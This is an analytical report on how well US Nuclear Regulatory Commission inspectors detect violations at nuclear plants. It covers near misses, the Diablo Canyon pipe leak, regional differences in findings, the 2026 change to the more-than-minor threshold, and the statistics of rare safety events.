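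This suggests that inspectors catch mistakes that plants overlook, but the gap of 138 to 10 exaggerates the difference. Plants must file formal event reports only for certain kinds of problems, so a faulty evaluation that engineers found and redid might not appear in them.

By contrast, an older comparison found that the NRC's public reports mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings identified by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry body that inspects its members' plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* describes how an anti-nuclear project of the consumer group Public Citizen obtained the institute's confidential reports.

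This does not mean that NRC inspectors detected fewer than half of the violations. They had access to the institute's findings, so in some cases they may have known about a shortcoming and left it out of their reports. Some of the shortcomings, such as unrealistic emergency exercises, may not have broken any NRC rule.

### Near misses

In *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2010* (2011), David Lochbaum, who directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviewed 14 "near misses" to look for problems that inspectors had missed. He defined near misses as events or discoveries that led the NRC to send a special team, which it is likely to do when the chance of core damage has risen at least tenfold. NRC staff spent about 6,300 hours a year overseeing each plant, and Lochbaum asked why they had not caught at least one of the problems beforehand.

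Lochbaum concluded that nearly all 14 events resulted from known faults that the plants had not fixed. At Surry in Virginia, an overheated electrical filter started a fire in one reactor's control room in November 2009. Workers asked for an investigation, but the company closed the request without one, and the same kind of filter caught fire in the other reactor's control room seven months later. At Wolf Creek in Kansas, an internal study in 2007 predicted leaks in a cooling system, and the pipes leaked in 2008 and again in 2009.

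In cases like these, inspectors missed the plant's failure to correct a fault. They could have caught this violation by reading the plant's records, without having to spot a hidden defect in the equipment.

*The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2012* (Lochbaum 2013) counted 56 near misses at 40 reactors over three years. After fires at River Bend in Louisiana in May 2012, an NRC team identified eight violations, all of which the agency rated Green. Some of the problems were old. The maker of the plant's circuit breakers had recommended as early as 1981 that plants exercise them periodically, and the team found no evidence that River Bend had ever done the recommended maintenance. The plant had tested only 14 of the 57 underground cables it considered vulnerable to moisture. At the Harris plant in North Carolina, valves that workers had never tested took as long as four hours and seven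 minutes to close, though they should have closed within five seconds.

A near miss doesn't always mean that inspectors missed a violation. When two unrelated electrical faults cut off Wolf Creek's outside power in January 2012, the NRC's team found no violations, and Lochbaum agreed there was no reason to think earlier tests should have found the faults. For the other events, someone would have to check whether inspectors had examined the equipment beforehand and what they had concluded. Lochbaum urged the NRC to do this after every special inspection and ask whether its baseline inspections could and should have found each violation. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the agency's most intensive inspection of troubled plants already included such a review by 2017.

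### Why failures are a selected sample

Even a perfect review of near misses could not show what share of defects inspectors find. A defect that inspectors find and the plant fixes does not go on to cause a failure, so investigations of failures leave out most of the inspectors' successes.

Suppose there are 100 similar defects. Inspectors find 90, and half of the remaining 10 cause a failure. Anyone who investigates those five failures will find that inspectors missed the defect every time. The same would be true if inspectors had found only 10 of the 100, although there would be 45 failures to investigate.

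Counting the defects inspectors found, as well as those revealed by failures, helps but isn't enough to calculate a detection rate. If inspectors found 90 defects and failures revealed another 5, the rate depends on what share of missed defects eventually cause a failure. If half do, inspectors missed 10 defects and their detection rate was 90 percent. If only one in 20 does, they missed 100 and the rate was 47 percent. The analyst needs to know this share, but missed defects that never cause a failure leave no record.

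Failures are also more likely to reveal serious defects than trivial ones, and old defects than new ones, because old defects have had more chances to cause a failure. Faults show up sooner in equipment that runs constantly than in backup systems that sit idle. So although the Robinson and River Bend cases show that a defect can survive for decades, they are weak evidence of how long a typical one lasts.

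Stories of good inspections have the opposite selection bias. At Oconee in South Carolina, the owner repaired a safety system on one reactor after it failed a test, but insisted that the identical systems on the other two reactors could not have the same problem. NRC inspectors kept pressing until the company tested them, and both failed. Lochbaum chose this as one of three outstanding catches in 2010 and said the examples did not come from a full review of the NRC's work.

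### The Diablo Canyon leak

The most detailed public account of a missed violation concerns a hole in a pipe at Diablo Canyon in California. The pipe belonged to the auxiliary feedwater system, a backup water supply that helps cool the reactor when the normal supply is unavailable. On 23 July 2020, while Unit 2 was off line because of an unrelated fault, an operator noticed water coming from the outdoor pipe rack. Workers found a hole a sixteenth of an inch across under damaged insulation. It was leaking 3.9 gallons a minute. Rain had soaked into the insulation and corroded the pipe from the outside. The plant inspected 40 sections of pipe and repaired seven places before restarting the reactor.

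NRC inspectors had checked this system twice that year and reported no problems. In April they had recorded a "complete walkdown", a physical inspection to check that the whole system is set up correctly and able to work. *The NRC's Oversight of the Auxiliary Feedwater System at Diablo Canyon* (2022), a report by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, compared that record with data from electronic badge readers. The inspectors had spent about five hours near the equipment of both reactors, although the procedure budgeted 12. They had spent seven minutes in Unit 1's pipe rack and had not entered Unit 2's. A senior regional official told investigators that this was not enough time to meet the inspection's objectives.

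In the *Assessment of the Office of Inspector General Event Inquiry*, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff defended the inspectors. The staff agreed that nobody had entered the Unit 2 pipe rack during the April inspection, but said inspectors had been there on general tours in January, February, March, June and July. The staff counted 9.5 hours for the inspection because they included activities such as reviewing documents and interviewing engineers. The COVID-19 pandemic had also just begun, and the agency had told resident inspectors to visit their plants only once every three working days and to do as much as possible remotely.

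Inspector General Feitel (2022) stood by the inquiry in *Reply to the NRC's Response*, arguing that "direct inspection" meant physically walking through the area and that inspectors and other NRC officials had used the term the same way.

The Inspector General has the better case on the walkdown itself. The NRC staff acknowledged that the procedure implied a physical inspection, and it is hard to call a walkdown complete if it left out an area containing part of the system. Official time records can also mislead researchers who use them to measure inspection effort. The agency recorded 9.5 hours for the April inspection, but inspectors spent barely half of that time near the equipment.

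A longer walkdown might still have missed the corrosion. The metal cover over the insulation hid it, and inspectors are not allowed to remove a plant's insulation. The staff argued that dents in such covers are common and usually harmless. Even an inspector who worried about this cover would have needed evidence of corrosion to require the plant to investigate whether the system could still work. One official told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that nobody could have identified the corrosion, while another thought the inspector should "probably" have questioned the crushed cover.

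If the staff are right, the inspectors acted reasonably but had almost no chance of detecting this type of corrosion. Inspectors also visited the pipe rack in other months and had several chances to see the damaged cover, so the more important failure may have been not recognizing it as a sign of corrosion. The NRC staff recommended training on corrosion under insulation, which inspectors had not received before.

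The episode also shows why counting missed violations can be misleading. The NRC Office of the Inspector General had written that the agency issued a notice of violation after the leak. The staff replied that there was only a Green finding, because the plant had failed to follow its own procedure for acting on industry warnings, some dating from 2009, and no NRC regulation required that procedure. Feitel conceded that there had been no formal notice. A researcher who counted only violations of NRC requirements would therefore omit this case.

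### From 846 findings to 16,000 missed ones

The best-known estimate of the total comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which reasoned that NRC inspectors might have found another 16,074 problems in 2011 if they had evaluated everything plants did. NRC senior managers once told the agency that its inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate 5 percent of a plant's activities in a year. The agency issued 846 Green findings in 2011, and the group assumed that problems were as frequent in the other 95 percent of activities (19 × 846 = 16,074).

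The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the inspected activities to be representative of the rest, and they aren't. The Union of Concerned Scientists itself noted that inspectors watch far more maintenance on emergency diesel generators than replacements of light bulbs. A mistake with a light bulb will rarely be serious enough to become a finding. At Diablo Canyon, half of the partial walkdowns from 2015 to 2020 covered just two systems. The NRC staff thought these were most likely the diesel generators and the auxiliary feedwater system, both among the most important for safety at that plant.

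The calculation also assumes that inspectors found every problem in the activities they examined, which lowers the estimate. The table shows how much the two assumptions affect the estimate, with the 5 percent figure and the 846 findings held constant.

| Inspected activities, compared with the rest | Missed if inspectors find every problem they examine | Missed if they find half |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to contain a problem | 16,100 | 33,000 |
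| Five times as likely | 3,200 | 7,300 |
| Ten times as likely | 1,600 | 4,100 |

The true ratio is unknown. Inspectors choose important equipment and follow up signs of trouble, which should make problems more common in their samples. But plants may take extra care with important equipment because they know inspectors will look at it, which would make problems less common. The first effect is probably stronger for findings, since a problem has to matter for safety before the NRC records it. If so, 16,074 overestimates the Green findings in uninspected activities, though the total number missed could still be in the thousands.

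The 5 percent figure is also uncertain because it is the managers' judgement rather than a measurement. Some Green findings come from equipment failures or from problems that the plant reported, so dividing all 846 by the share of activities inspected would overstate the total even if the sample were representative.

The NRC could test the main assumption by choosing some inspection samples at random. If inspectors found problems half as often in the random samples as in those they chose themselves, analysts could apply the lower rate to uninspected activities. Inspectors would have to spend some time on equipment they thought was probably fine, and the result would still omit problems they saw but failed to recognise.

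## How findings vary with the inspector, the region and the reporting threshold

Two plants with the same fault can end up with different records. One inspector may miss the fault, or decide that it is minor and leave it out of the report, while another reports it. Even if both inspectors report it, the officials who rate its significance may rate one case Green and the other White.

If inspectors notice half of all violations and document half of those, a quarter enter the record, the same share as if they noticed a quarter and documented every one. Counts of findings can't distinguish these cases. Feinstein's comparison of NRC inspectors couldn't either, because it relied on recorded violations. The later rating of a finding affects its colour and the oversight that follows, but not the number of findings.

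One way to separate these sources of variation is to give several people the same facts and compare what they do. The NRC did this for documentation in 2014, and researchers did it for ratings in a study published in 2026. Neither exercise tested whether participants would notice a problem themselves, because they were told what each problem was.

### The gap between regions

The NRC's four regional offices follow the same inspection procedures. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compared their results using NRC data on findings, violations and inspection hours, along with interviews and visits to five plants. It paid most attention to "nonescalated" cases, which are the lower-risk findings and less severe violations. CBS News' *Nuclear plant safety reports show wildly varying results*, an Associated Press story based on an early copy of the study, reported that these made up 98 percent of all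 violations the NRC identified. It gave these figures for 2000 to 2012:

| Region | Reactors | Lower-level violations | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 21 | 3,225 | 153.6 |
| Midwest | 24 | 3,148 | 131.2 |
| Northeast | 26 | 2,518 | 96.8 |
| Southeast | 33 | 1,885 | 57.1 |

That is about 12 a year for each reactor in the West and 4 in the Southeast. Part of the gap arises because these figures are per reactor, while the NRC plans its inspections by site and more of the West's sites had a single reactor. The West's 21 reactors stood at 14 sites, and the Southeast's 33 stood at 18. The totals per site are about 230 in the West and 105 in the Southeast, which lowers the ratio from 2.7 to 2.2.

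GAO found that the data supported neither of the explanations NRC officials suggested for the gap, which were differences in inspection time and reactor age. The West had the fewest inspection hours of any region but recorded the most lower-level violations. GAO thought it more plausible that some Southeastern plants were better maintained, because companies that owned several plants there could share resources among them. It also suggested that the West's office might enforce the rules more aggressively, and that regions might interpret the guidance differently because lower-level violations received little review.

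GAO found that more serious violations varied less between regions than lower-level ones, which offers a partial check on these explanations. If Southeastern plants had really broken the rules at less than half the Western rate, they should also have had noticeably fewer serious violations, unless serious and minor lapses have unrelated causes. Serious violations are rare (only about two per reactor over the 13 years, if they made up 2 percent of the total), but there were enough to reveal a difference that large. Most of the gap therefore probably came from what inspectors chose to document, although the plants may also have differed somewhat.

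The lower-level counts did, however, partly match the counts of serious violations. Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Perry in Ohio were among the five worst plants for both lower-level violations per reactor and serious violations. But Cooper in Nebraska, which had the most lower-level violations, at 363, was not among the five worst for serious ones.

The NRC (2013) agreed, in a letter to Congress from its chairman, Allison Macfarlane, that the regions differed in how many low-significance findings they identified. It maintained that its oversight was reliable, pointed out that the more serious findings were similar across regions, and promised to study the causes of the difference. It then ran a tabletop exercise in which staff from headquarters and all four regions identified performance deficiencies and judged their significance using the official guidance.

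According to GAO, the NRC reported that its *Analysis of the Causes of the Regional Differences*, released in January 2015, confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. This is better evidence about documentation than the regional counts are, because it doesn't depend on the condition of the plants. But it can't show how much of the gap came from documentation, or whether Western inspectors also noticed more. An NRC blog post, which Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire reposted as *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015), said the variation did not create a safety issue and gave improper maintenance of minor electrical transformers as an example of the problems involved.

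### How the regions converged

The gap between regions in Green findings peaked in 2013, according to King. In 2015 the NRC issued guidance and trained inspectors on when a deficiency is more than minor, and the gap eventually narrowed. The total number of Green findings also began to fall in 2015, so the regions that had documented the most must have started documenting fewer.

The training was only one reason for the fall. King also cited a 2017 change to the NRC's "backfit" process, which governs when the agency can impose new requirements on existing plants, and a major 2019 revision of the examples inspectors used to recognise minor issues. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted inspections in 2020, when findings reached their lowest point.

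The reporting threshold should affect self-revealed findings less than NRC-identified ones, because a self-revealed fault has already affected equipment or operations and is harder to call minor. Self-revealed findings fell by 25 to 50 percent over about 20 years, depending on the years compared. NRC-identified findings fell much more steeply from 2015 to 2020, then rose more from 2021 to 2024. If better plant performance had been the only cause, the two kinds would probably have followed more similar paths. The steeper fall in NRC-identified findings suggests that inspectors were documenting less of what they noticed, noticing less, or both.

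Greater agreement also doesn't mean that the regions settled on the right threshold. If the Western office had been recording early signs of real trouble, useful information was lost when its reporting became more like the other regions'. The NRC gave the training only once, and its effect on agreement weakened as inspectors left and new ones arrived. Concerns about inconsistent screening appeared again in several surveys and evaluations between 2015 and 2023.

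The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the NRC's Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that staff followed agency guidance when screening issues. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because two inspectors can both follow vague guidance and screen the same issue differently.

The auditors checked 142 traditional enforcement violations, which the NRC handles outside the colour system, and found that staff had entered 50 of them incorrectly in the agency's database. Thirteen should not have been classed as traditional enforcement. Staff had also documented 12 of the 142 incorrectly in inspection reports. A known programming flaw could make even correct entries appear wrong when someone extracted the data.

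Most of these mistakes were in how staff labelled violations, so they affect studies that sort violations by type, source or severity more than they affect simple totals. The 35 percent error rate may not apply to ordinary Green findings, which the auditors did not check in the same way.

### Different ratings for the same case

Officials can also disagree about how serious a documented problem is. *An Evaluation of Decision Variability in Two Nuclear Power Regulatory Processes* (2026), published in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, reported a "noise audit", which measures how much decisions vary when everyone has the same information. The researchers wrote case files in the NRC's usual format and sent them to regional administrators, division directors and other officials who averaged about 14 years' experience with such decisions.

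Ten officials read about five events and chose a response to each, with options ranging from no additional inspection to a full incident investigation team. The same ten and three others assigned colours to five findings in a separate set of files. Each set had two low-risk cases, one medium-risk case and two high-risk cases, and the researchers made the risk more obvious in some files than in others. One expert judged which answers fitted the NRC's procedures and the level of risk.

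| | Choosing an inspection | Rating significance |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, obvious | All agreed | 58% Green, 42% White |
| Low risk, less obvious | All agreed | 50% Green, 50% White |
| Medium risk | 56% baseline inspection, 44% special inspection | 59% Green, 33% White, 8% Yellow |
| Choices that matched the expert's view, all five cases | 96% | 64% |

The 96 percent figure overstates how much the officials agreed with each other, because the expert accepted more than one answer in some cases. On the medium-risk event, officials split almost evenly between routine inspection and a special team, and the expert considered both reasonable. Officials also disagreed on the high-risk events. When the risk was obvious, 78 percent chose an "augmented" team (a step above a special one), but 11 percent did when it was less obvious. Across all five events, two officials picked at random would have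 made the same choice about 77 percent of the time.

These choices affect how many findings are recorded, because a special team examines an event more closely than routine inspectors do. The team at Clinton recorded three findings from one mishap. If a different official had left a similar event to the resident inspectors, they might have recorded fewer.

The ratings varied more. Officials chose a more severe colour than the expert expected in 21 percent of ratings and a less severe one in about 16 percent. Almost half of the officials chose White for the low-risk cases, which were meant to be clearly or probably Green. Officials can consider things the calculation leaves out, such as lost safety margins, but their choice is still surprising because the calculated increase in core damage frequency was below one in ten million a year, less than a tenth of the threshold between Green and White.

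The files may have contributed to this, because each included an explanation of why the finding had not been screened as Green at an earlier stage, which could have suggested to readers that it was serious. The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios might not have conveyed the intended risk. The results apply only to findings that have reached this later stage, not to those that inspectors rate Green through the simple screening questions.

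The published percentages imply that only nine people answered each inspection question and about twelve rated each finding, so one changed answer would move a result by 8 to 11 percentage points. A second expert might also have disagreed about which answers were acceptable. The 64 percent figure shows that experienced officials can disagree, but it is a poor estimate of how often they do.

The officials also worked alone, whereas in practice they can ask the company for information, request more risk analysis and discuss the case with colleagues before a panel with four voting members decides. Voting alone would not remove much of the disagreement, so most of any reduction would have to come from discussion. If 42 percent of officials favour White, as in the obvious low-risk case, a random panel of four would have a majority for White 20 percent of the time, a majority for Green 44 percent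 of the time and a tie the rest of the time. The researchers recommended that officials record their own judgements before the meeting so that the panel begins with independent views.

### What now counts as minor

The NRC responded to inconsistent documentation by changing the more-than-minor threshold. Under the old test, inspectors asked, for example, whether a deficiency could "reasonably be viewed as a precursor to a significant event". The NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria* noted that the guidance did not define this phrase or several others, and that staff with similar training could interpret them differently.

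The commissioners approved a new test in March 2026, as NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records, and it took effect on 18 May. A deficiency now generally becomes a finding only if it had an actual effect. The main changes, as King and Morgan Lewis described them, work roughly like this:

| Area | Finding | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| Events that could start an accident | The deficiency caused an unplanned scram | It made a scram more likely but caused no scram and affected no supporting system |
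| Safety equipment | The equipment could not do its job, or the plant needed repairs, compensating measures or a new analysis to keep it usable | The equipment lost some safety margin but could still do its job without any of these |
| Emergency planning | The deficiency weakened one of the most important emergency functions | It affected only less important parts of the plan |
| Security | A failed feature would have hampered the plant's defence | The lapse had a smaller effect |

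At a public meeting in October 2025, NRC staff said that many deficiencies then classed as Green could become minor, particularly calculation errors that did not stop equipment from working (NRC, *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Rebaselining Public Meeting*, 2025).

The new test should make documentation more consistent, because inspectors are more likely to agree on whether a reactor shut down than on whether a deficiency might have led to something worse. The NRC staff also argued that the old Green category was too broad to be informative, because it could include both a harmless arithmetic mistake about a piece of equipment and an error that had disabled it.

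Screening still requires some judgement, because the outcome for safety equipment often depends on whether it was "operable", meaning able to perform its required safety function, and engineers can disagree about that. A company that wants to avoid a finding now has more reason to argue that no new analysis is needed to show its equipment would have worked. NRC staff who disagree about how to screen a deficiency must take it to a review board, subject to approval by a director at headquarters. This should reduce differences between regions, but only for disputes that someone raises.

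The NRC has also made it easier for inspectors to drop unclear cases. When they cannot easily tell what a plant's licence or design requires, or whether a rule applies, they can stop work without deciding whether the plant broke a rule, as long as the problem would be no worse than Green. NRC's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) explains that this option once covered only questions about a plant's licensing basis, but the agency extended it to design and regulatory requirements. Under the NRC screening manual, managers must review open questions weekly and consider whether to continue work on them. Two inspectors could notice the same possible violation and leave different records because one had a quicker way to resolve the question.

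The threshold changed on different dates for different inspection areas. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) added more-than-minor criteria for workers' radiation exposure on 3 August 2026, and its *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) added them for radioactive releases and public exposure four days later. The revision on workers' exposure also changed the ratings. A "substantial potential for overexposure" used to be enough for a colour above Green, but it is now only a sign that a deficiency is more than minor. Researchers who compare serious findings from before and after 3 August will therefore have to account for changes in both rating and documentation.

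### Fewer findings from the same violations

Under the new threshold, regions can agree more while their inspectors record less. Suppose two regions each have 100 violations in a year, all of which are also performance deficiencies, and inspectors notice half of those that affected equipment and half of those that did not. Under the old test, inspectors in the strict region document 80 percent of the violations they notice that did not affect equipment, and inspectors in the lenient region document 20 percent.

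| Effect on equipment | Violations | Noticed | Findings, strict region, old test | Findings, lenient region, old test | Findings, either region, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could not do its job | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Usable only after repairs or new analysis | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| No effect | 60 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 44 | 26 | 20 |

The new test eliminates the difference in findings between the regions. Findings fall by 55 percent in the strict region and 23 percent in the lenient one, although the plants commit as many violations as before and inspectors notice just as many. Someone who saw only these totals might conclude that the plants had improved, especially in the strict region.

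If violations with no effect on equipment doubled from 60 to 120 because maintenance standards were slipping, findings under the old test would rise from 44 to 68 in the strict region and from 26 to 32 in the lenient one. Under the new test, they would stay at 20 in both. If small lapses predict serious ones, the new test hides an early sign of trouble that the old test showed, though less clearly in the lenient region. If they don't, the new test mostly leaves out findings that have little bearing on safety.

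The NRC's count of findings after May 2026 is therefore a poor measure of whether plants are getting safer, especially since the agency also cut inspection hours that year. Self-revealed findings should be easier to compare before and after the change, because most of them already involved an actual effect on the plant.

### Disagreement within the NRC

Some NRC staff objected to the new threshold. King told the commissioners that staff had considered a "non-concurrence" (a formal dissent under NRC procedure) about the screening process, but the document and the official response to it are not public. The proposal's sign-off sheet lists the Midwest regional office as "non-concur". That office had recorded the second-highest rate of lower-level violations in GAO's study.

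The published NRC evaluation indicates some of the concerns that staff weighed. A strict requirement for actual effects could make it harder to document repeated failures or large losses of safety margin. It could also hide an underlying problem if a plant quickly restored the equipment without fixing the cause. Small findings help inspectors judge a plant's safety culture, meaning how its staff and managers treat safety in everyday decisions, so fewer findings give inspectors less evidence.

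Staff comments led to a broader final version, which counts all inoperable safety equipment as more than minor. Inspectors can also document a deficiency that had no actual effect if it is new, keeps recurring or involves a substantial loss of margin. They need agreement from headquarters to document such a deficiency but not to treat it as minor, so a busy inspector has a reason to leave it out.

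The third change added a list of "noteworthy" documents from the plant's corrective action programme to public inspection reports. Inspectors can use it to record the document number and a brief description of a problem that fell below the threshold, so that later inspectors can check whether the plant fixed it. Researchers could count these entries alongside findings to recover some of the information in the old records. But inspectors decide which problems are noteworthy, so the list could bring back the inconsistency that the new threshold was meant to remove.

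NRC documents differ on what the change means for transparency. NRC staff argued in their evaluation that the public would better understand a smaller set of findings that all involved real effects. King warned in the proposal that a noticeable drop in findings could reduce outside confidence in the transparency and rigour of inspections. Both could be true, because a reader of a single report may get a clearer idea of what mattered at that plant, while someone trying to measure how often plants break the rules, or how much inspectors catch, will have less data.

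## How plant safety is measured when accidents are rare

Since the NRC began work in 1975, only one accident has damaged the core of a US power reactor, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The accident record is therefore nearly useless for judging inspections. If each of about 95 reactors had a 1 in 20,000 chance of core damage a year, the fleet would have an 89 percent chance of going 25 years without core damage. If the risk doubled at every reactor, the chance would still be 79 percent.

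Because accidents are rare, researchers use more common events as substitutes. A good substitute should rise and fall with accident risk and happen often enough to analyse. It also shouldn't depend on the inspectors whose work it is used to evaluate.

### Scrams

Plants must report unplanned scrams to the NRC, and King called the data objective because it is hard to dispute whether a reactor shut down. Each scram also has some connection to accident risk, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops and other systems have to remove it.

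Most scrams put little strain on those systems. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) lists 41 initiating events in 2022, meaning unplanned events that force a running reactor to shut down. Of these, 34 were "general transients", which had no direct effect on the systems that remove heat. Five involved a loss of feedwater, the reactor's normal water supply, and two a loss of the condenser that normally carries heat away. Total scrams could therefore fall by a third because plants had fewer false alarms, even if the more dangerous kinds stayed just as common.

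Operators also partly control the number of scrams. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a log on a trade website, lists 771 scrams since 2011, and operators started 311 of them by hand. If managers pressed operators to keep a troubled reactor running, there would be fewer scrams even though the risk was higher. The number of scrams depends on how long a reactor runs, so the NRC's indicator counts them per 7,000 hours of operation.

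Some changes in accident risk have nothing to do with how well a plant is run. Loss of power from the outside grid is among the more dangerous events that can start an accident. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (2024), weather contributed to 33 percent of these losses in 2009–2023, up from 16 percent in 1987–2008. A stormy decade raises the risk of an accident, but it isn't evidence that inspectors have become less effective.

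### Accident sequence precursors

The NRC's precursor programme is meant to identify the events that came closest to an accident. Staff start with the event reports that plants must file, screen out most of them, and calculate the probability of core damage for each of the rest, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

If equipment was broken or unavailable, analysts calculate how much this raised the probability of core damage while the fault lasted. The fault counts as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million. The estimate for Clinton was 3.8 in a million. If something forced the reactor to shut down, analysts calculate the probability that core damage would follow. The event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million and at least as high as it would be after a permanent loss of both feedwater and the condenser at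 the same plant. The second condition has excluded ordinary scrams since 1988.

Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024 (Hunter 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). NRC staff analysed 24 of the events and classed nine as precursors. They added a tenth precursor for which the plant had filed no report.

A higher count of precursors doesn't always mean more risk. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana shut down the reactor. Analysts put the probability of core damage at 6 in a million, but didn't count the event because the threshold for that plant was 18 in a million. In July they counted a loss of outside power at South Texas, where the probability was 4 in a million. The programme also counts each affected reactor separately, so one failed generator part at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania produced two precursors.

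The count also gives every precursor the same weight. There were 74 from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. The NRC publishes an index that adds up their risk, but a couple of events can dominate it.

Precursors can appear or disappear when analysts revise their models, even if nothing has changed at the plants. At Clinton, the NRC's estimate was in the White range. Other assumptions about the crew's chance of recovering the generator gave Yellow or Green results, and a Green result does not count as a precursor.

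Counting event reports would avoid the risk models. Plants filed 138 reports in 2023 (Hunter 2024, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*) and 20 percent more in 2024. But a report does not always mean that something failed. In 2024, staff analysed an air pocket in an emergency cooling pipe at the Dresden plant in Illinois. The plant later withdrew its report because a contractor had concluded that the system would have worked anyway.

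### Abnormal occurrences, indicators and radiation doses

Few abnormal occurrences now come from nuclear plants. *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (King, 2026) listed nine for fiscal year 2025, none of them at a commercial nuclear plant. Four were medical events, and another was the loss of a radioactive source used in industrial imaging. NRC staff had missed two of the nine in the years they happened, so the yearly totals are unreliable.

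Inspections can also lead the NRC to record an abnormal occurrence. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (1989) included one at the Surry plant in Virginia for "significant deficiencies in management controls". The NRC based this on a series of inspections and enforcement actions that ended in proposed fines of $500,000, rather than on a single accident. If the inspectors had looked less closely, the NRC might have had nothing to report. Cases like this would complicate Feinstein's attempt to relate undetected violations to abnormal occurrences.

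Plants calculate their own performance indicators, which include scrams, the reliability of safety equipment and performance in emergency drills. The NRC gives each indicator a colour. King reported that every indicator that left Green from 2015 to 2024 involved a plant transient, a sudden disturbance such as an unplanned shutdown. The other indicators stayed Green throughout, so their colours could not have distinguished good plants from bad ones, although the underlying numbers might.

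A plant close to a threshold has a reason to keep its indicator count low, either by running better or by interpreting the reporting rules in its own favour. Outright misreporting seems to be a smaller problem. Inspectors who checked the figures documented very few violations or findings, and very few of those changed a plant's level of oversight. King cited this record when proposing to end the separate procedure for these checks and move its important parts into other inspections.

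Plants also measure the radiation dose that each worker receives. Unlike accidents, doses provide data from every plant every year, but they are only loosely related to core damage. Workers receive much of their dose while maintaining radioactive equipment, so a plant that put off repairs could lower its doses while becoming more dangerous. A dose above the legal limit may be more informative. In May 1988 a Surry worker exceeded the quarterly limit, partly because the plant had not properly corrected the causes of an earlier event.

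### Which measures depend on inspectors

| Measure | Who reports it | What inspectors contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Scrams | The plant | Nothing to the count |
| Worker radiation doses | The plant | Very little |
| Performance indicators | The plant | Checks on the figures |
| Precursors | The plant, then NRC risk analysts | Findings that often supply the result |
| Abnormal occurrences | The NRC | Sometimes the whole case |
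| Findings | The NRC | Everything except what the plant or a failure brought to light |

Precursors are the hardest measure to classify, because they draw on both NRC findings and plants' own reports. When a finding already has a colour rating, the NRC normally uses that rating as the precursor result. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 were based on findings rated, or provisionally rated, above Green, but in seven of those eight cases the plant itself had reported the problem. The exception was a generator that failed a 24-hour test at Waterford in October 2024, which was counted only because of a preliminary finding.

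An event can also count as a precursor without a finding. After a generator failed at Sequoyah in Tennessee in 2023, the NRC dropped a preliminary finding because it decided there had been no performance deficiency. Its analysts then did a separate calculation and counted a precursor at each of the two reactors. An inspector's strictness should therefore affect the number of precursors much less than the number of findings.

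Measures of safety that don't depend on inspectors still depend on plant staff to notice problems and report them honestly. In May 1988 a seal failed at the Surry plant, and 30,000 gallons of water drained from the cavity above the reactor in five minutes. The NRC did not learn of it until 30 August.

Findings are a poor measure of safety in a study of inspection, because more inspection can raise the number of findings even as violations fall. Suppose a plant has 10 violations a year and inspectors find 30 percent of them, or 3. The NRC then adds inspection hours, which raises the detection rate to 50 percent and leads the plant to cut its violations to 8. Inspectors now record 4 findings, a third more than before, even though violations have fallen by 20 percent.

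Some studies could use findings as both the treatment and the outcome, by asking whether plants with many findings in one year have fewer in the next, but this is also unreliable. If the same strict inspector covers a plant in both years, both counts will be high and the findings will seem to have had no effect. If the first count was high by chance, the second will usually be lower even if nobody fixed anything, and the findings will seem to have worked. Researchers can still use findings as the treatment, but they need an outcome that doesn't depend on inspectors' judgment, such as scrams.

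### How many events a study needs

Suppose a researcher tests whether a cut in inspection raised the rate of some event by 30 percent by comparing equal periods before and after the cut. If the expected number of events before the cut is N, a 30 percent increase would make it 1.3N afterwards, a difference of 0.3N. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of each equals its mean, so the variance of the difference is N + 1.3N = 2.3N and its standard deviation is √(2.3N).

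Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. To meet both standards, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, which is 1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second. That gives

0.3N = 2.8 × √(2.3N), so N = 2.8² × 2.3 / 0.3² ≈ 200

The study needs about 200 events in the period before the cut, but only about 24 to detect a doubling of the rate. The table converts these numbers into years, using counts for the whole US fleet.

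| Measure | Events a year | Years needed on each side, 30% rise | Years needed on each side, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events, 2020–2022 | 43 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Precursors, 2015–2024 | 7.4 | 27 | 3.2 |
| Precursors with a core damage probability of at least 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 120 |

The first row is slightly off because Johnson and Ma can count one scram in several categories. Based on NukeWorker's log, there have been about 50 scrams a year since 2011, which would shorten the wait in that row to four years. At the 2024 rate of 10 precursors a year, the wait in the second row would fall from 27 years to 20. A researcher who studied a single reactor would need more than 400 years of data on initiating events.

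Even these figures are optimistic. If the variance in the number of events is twice the mean, as it could be when one fault is counted as an event at each of two reactors, the study needs twice as many events. Many things besides inspection can also change at nuclear plants in a decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison is not convincing.

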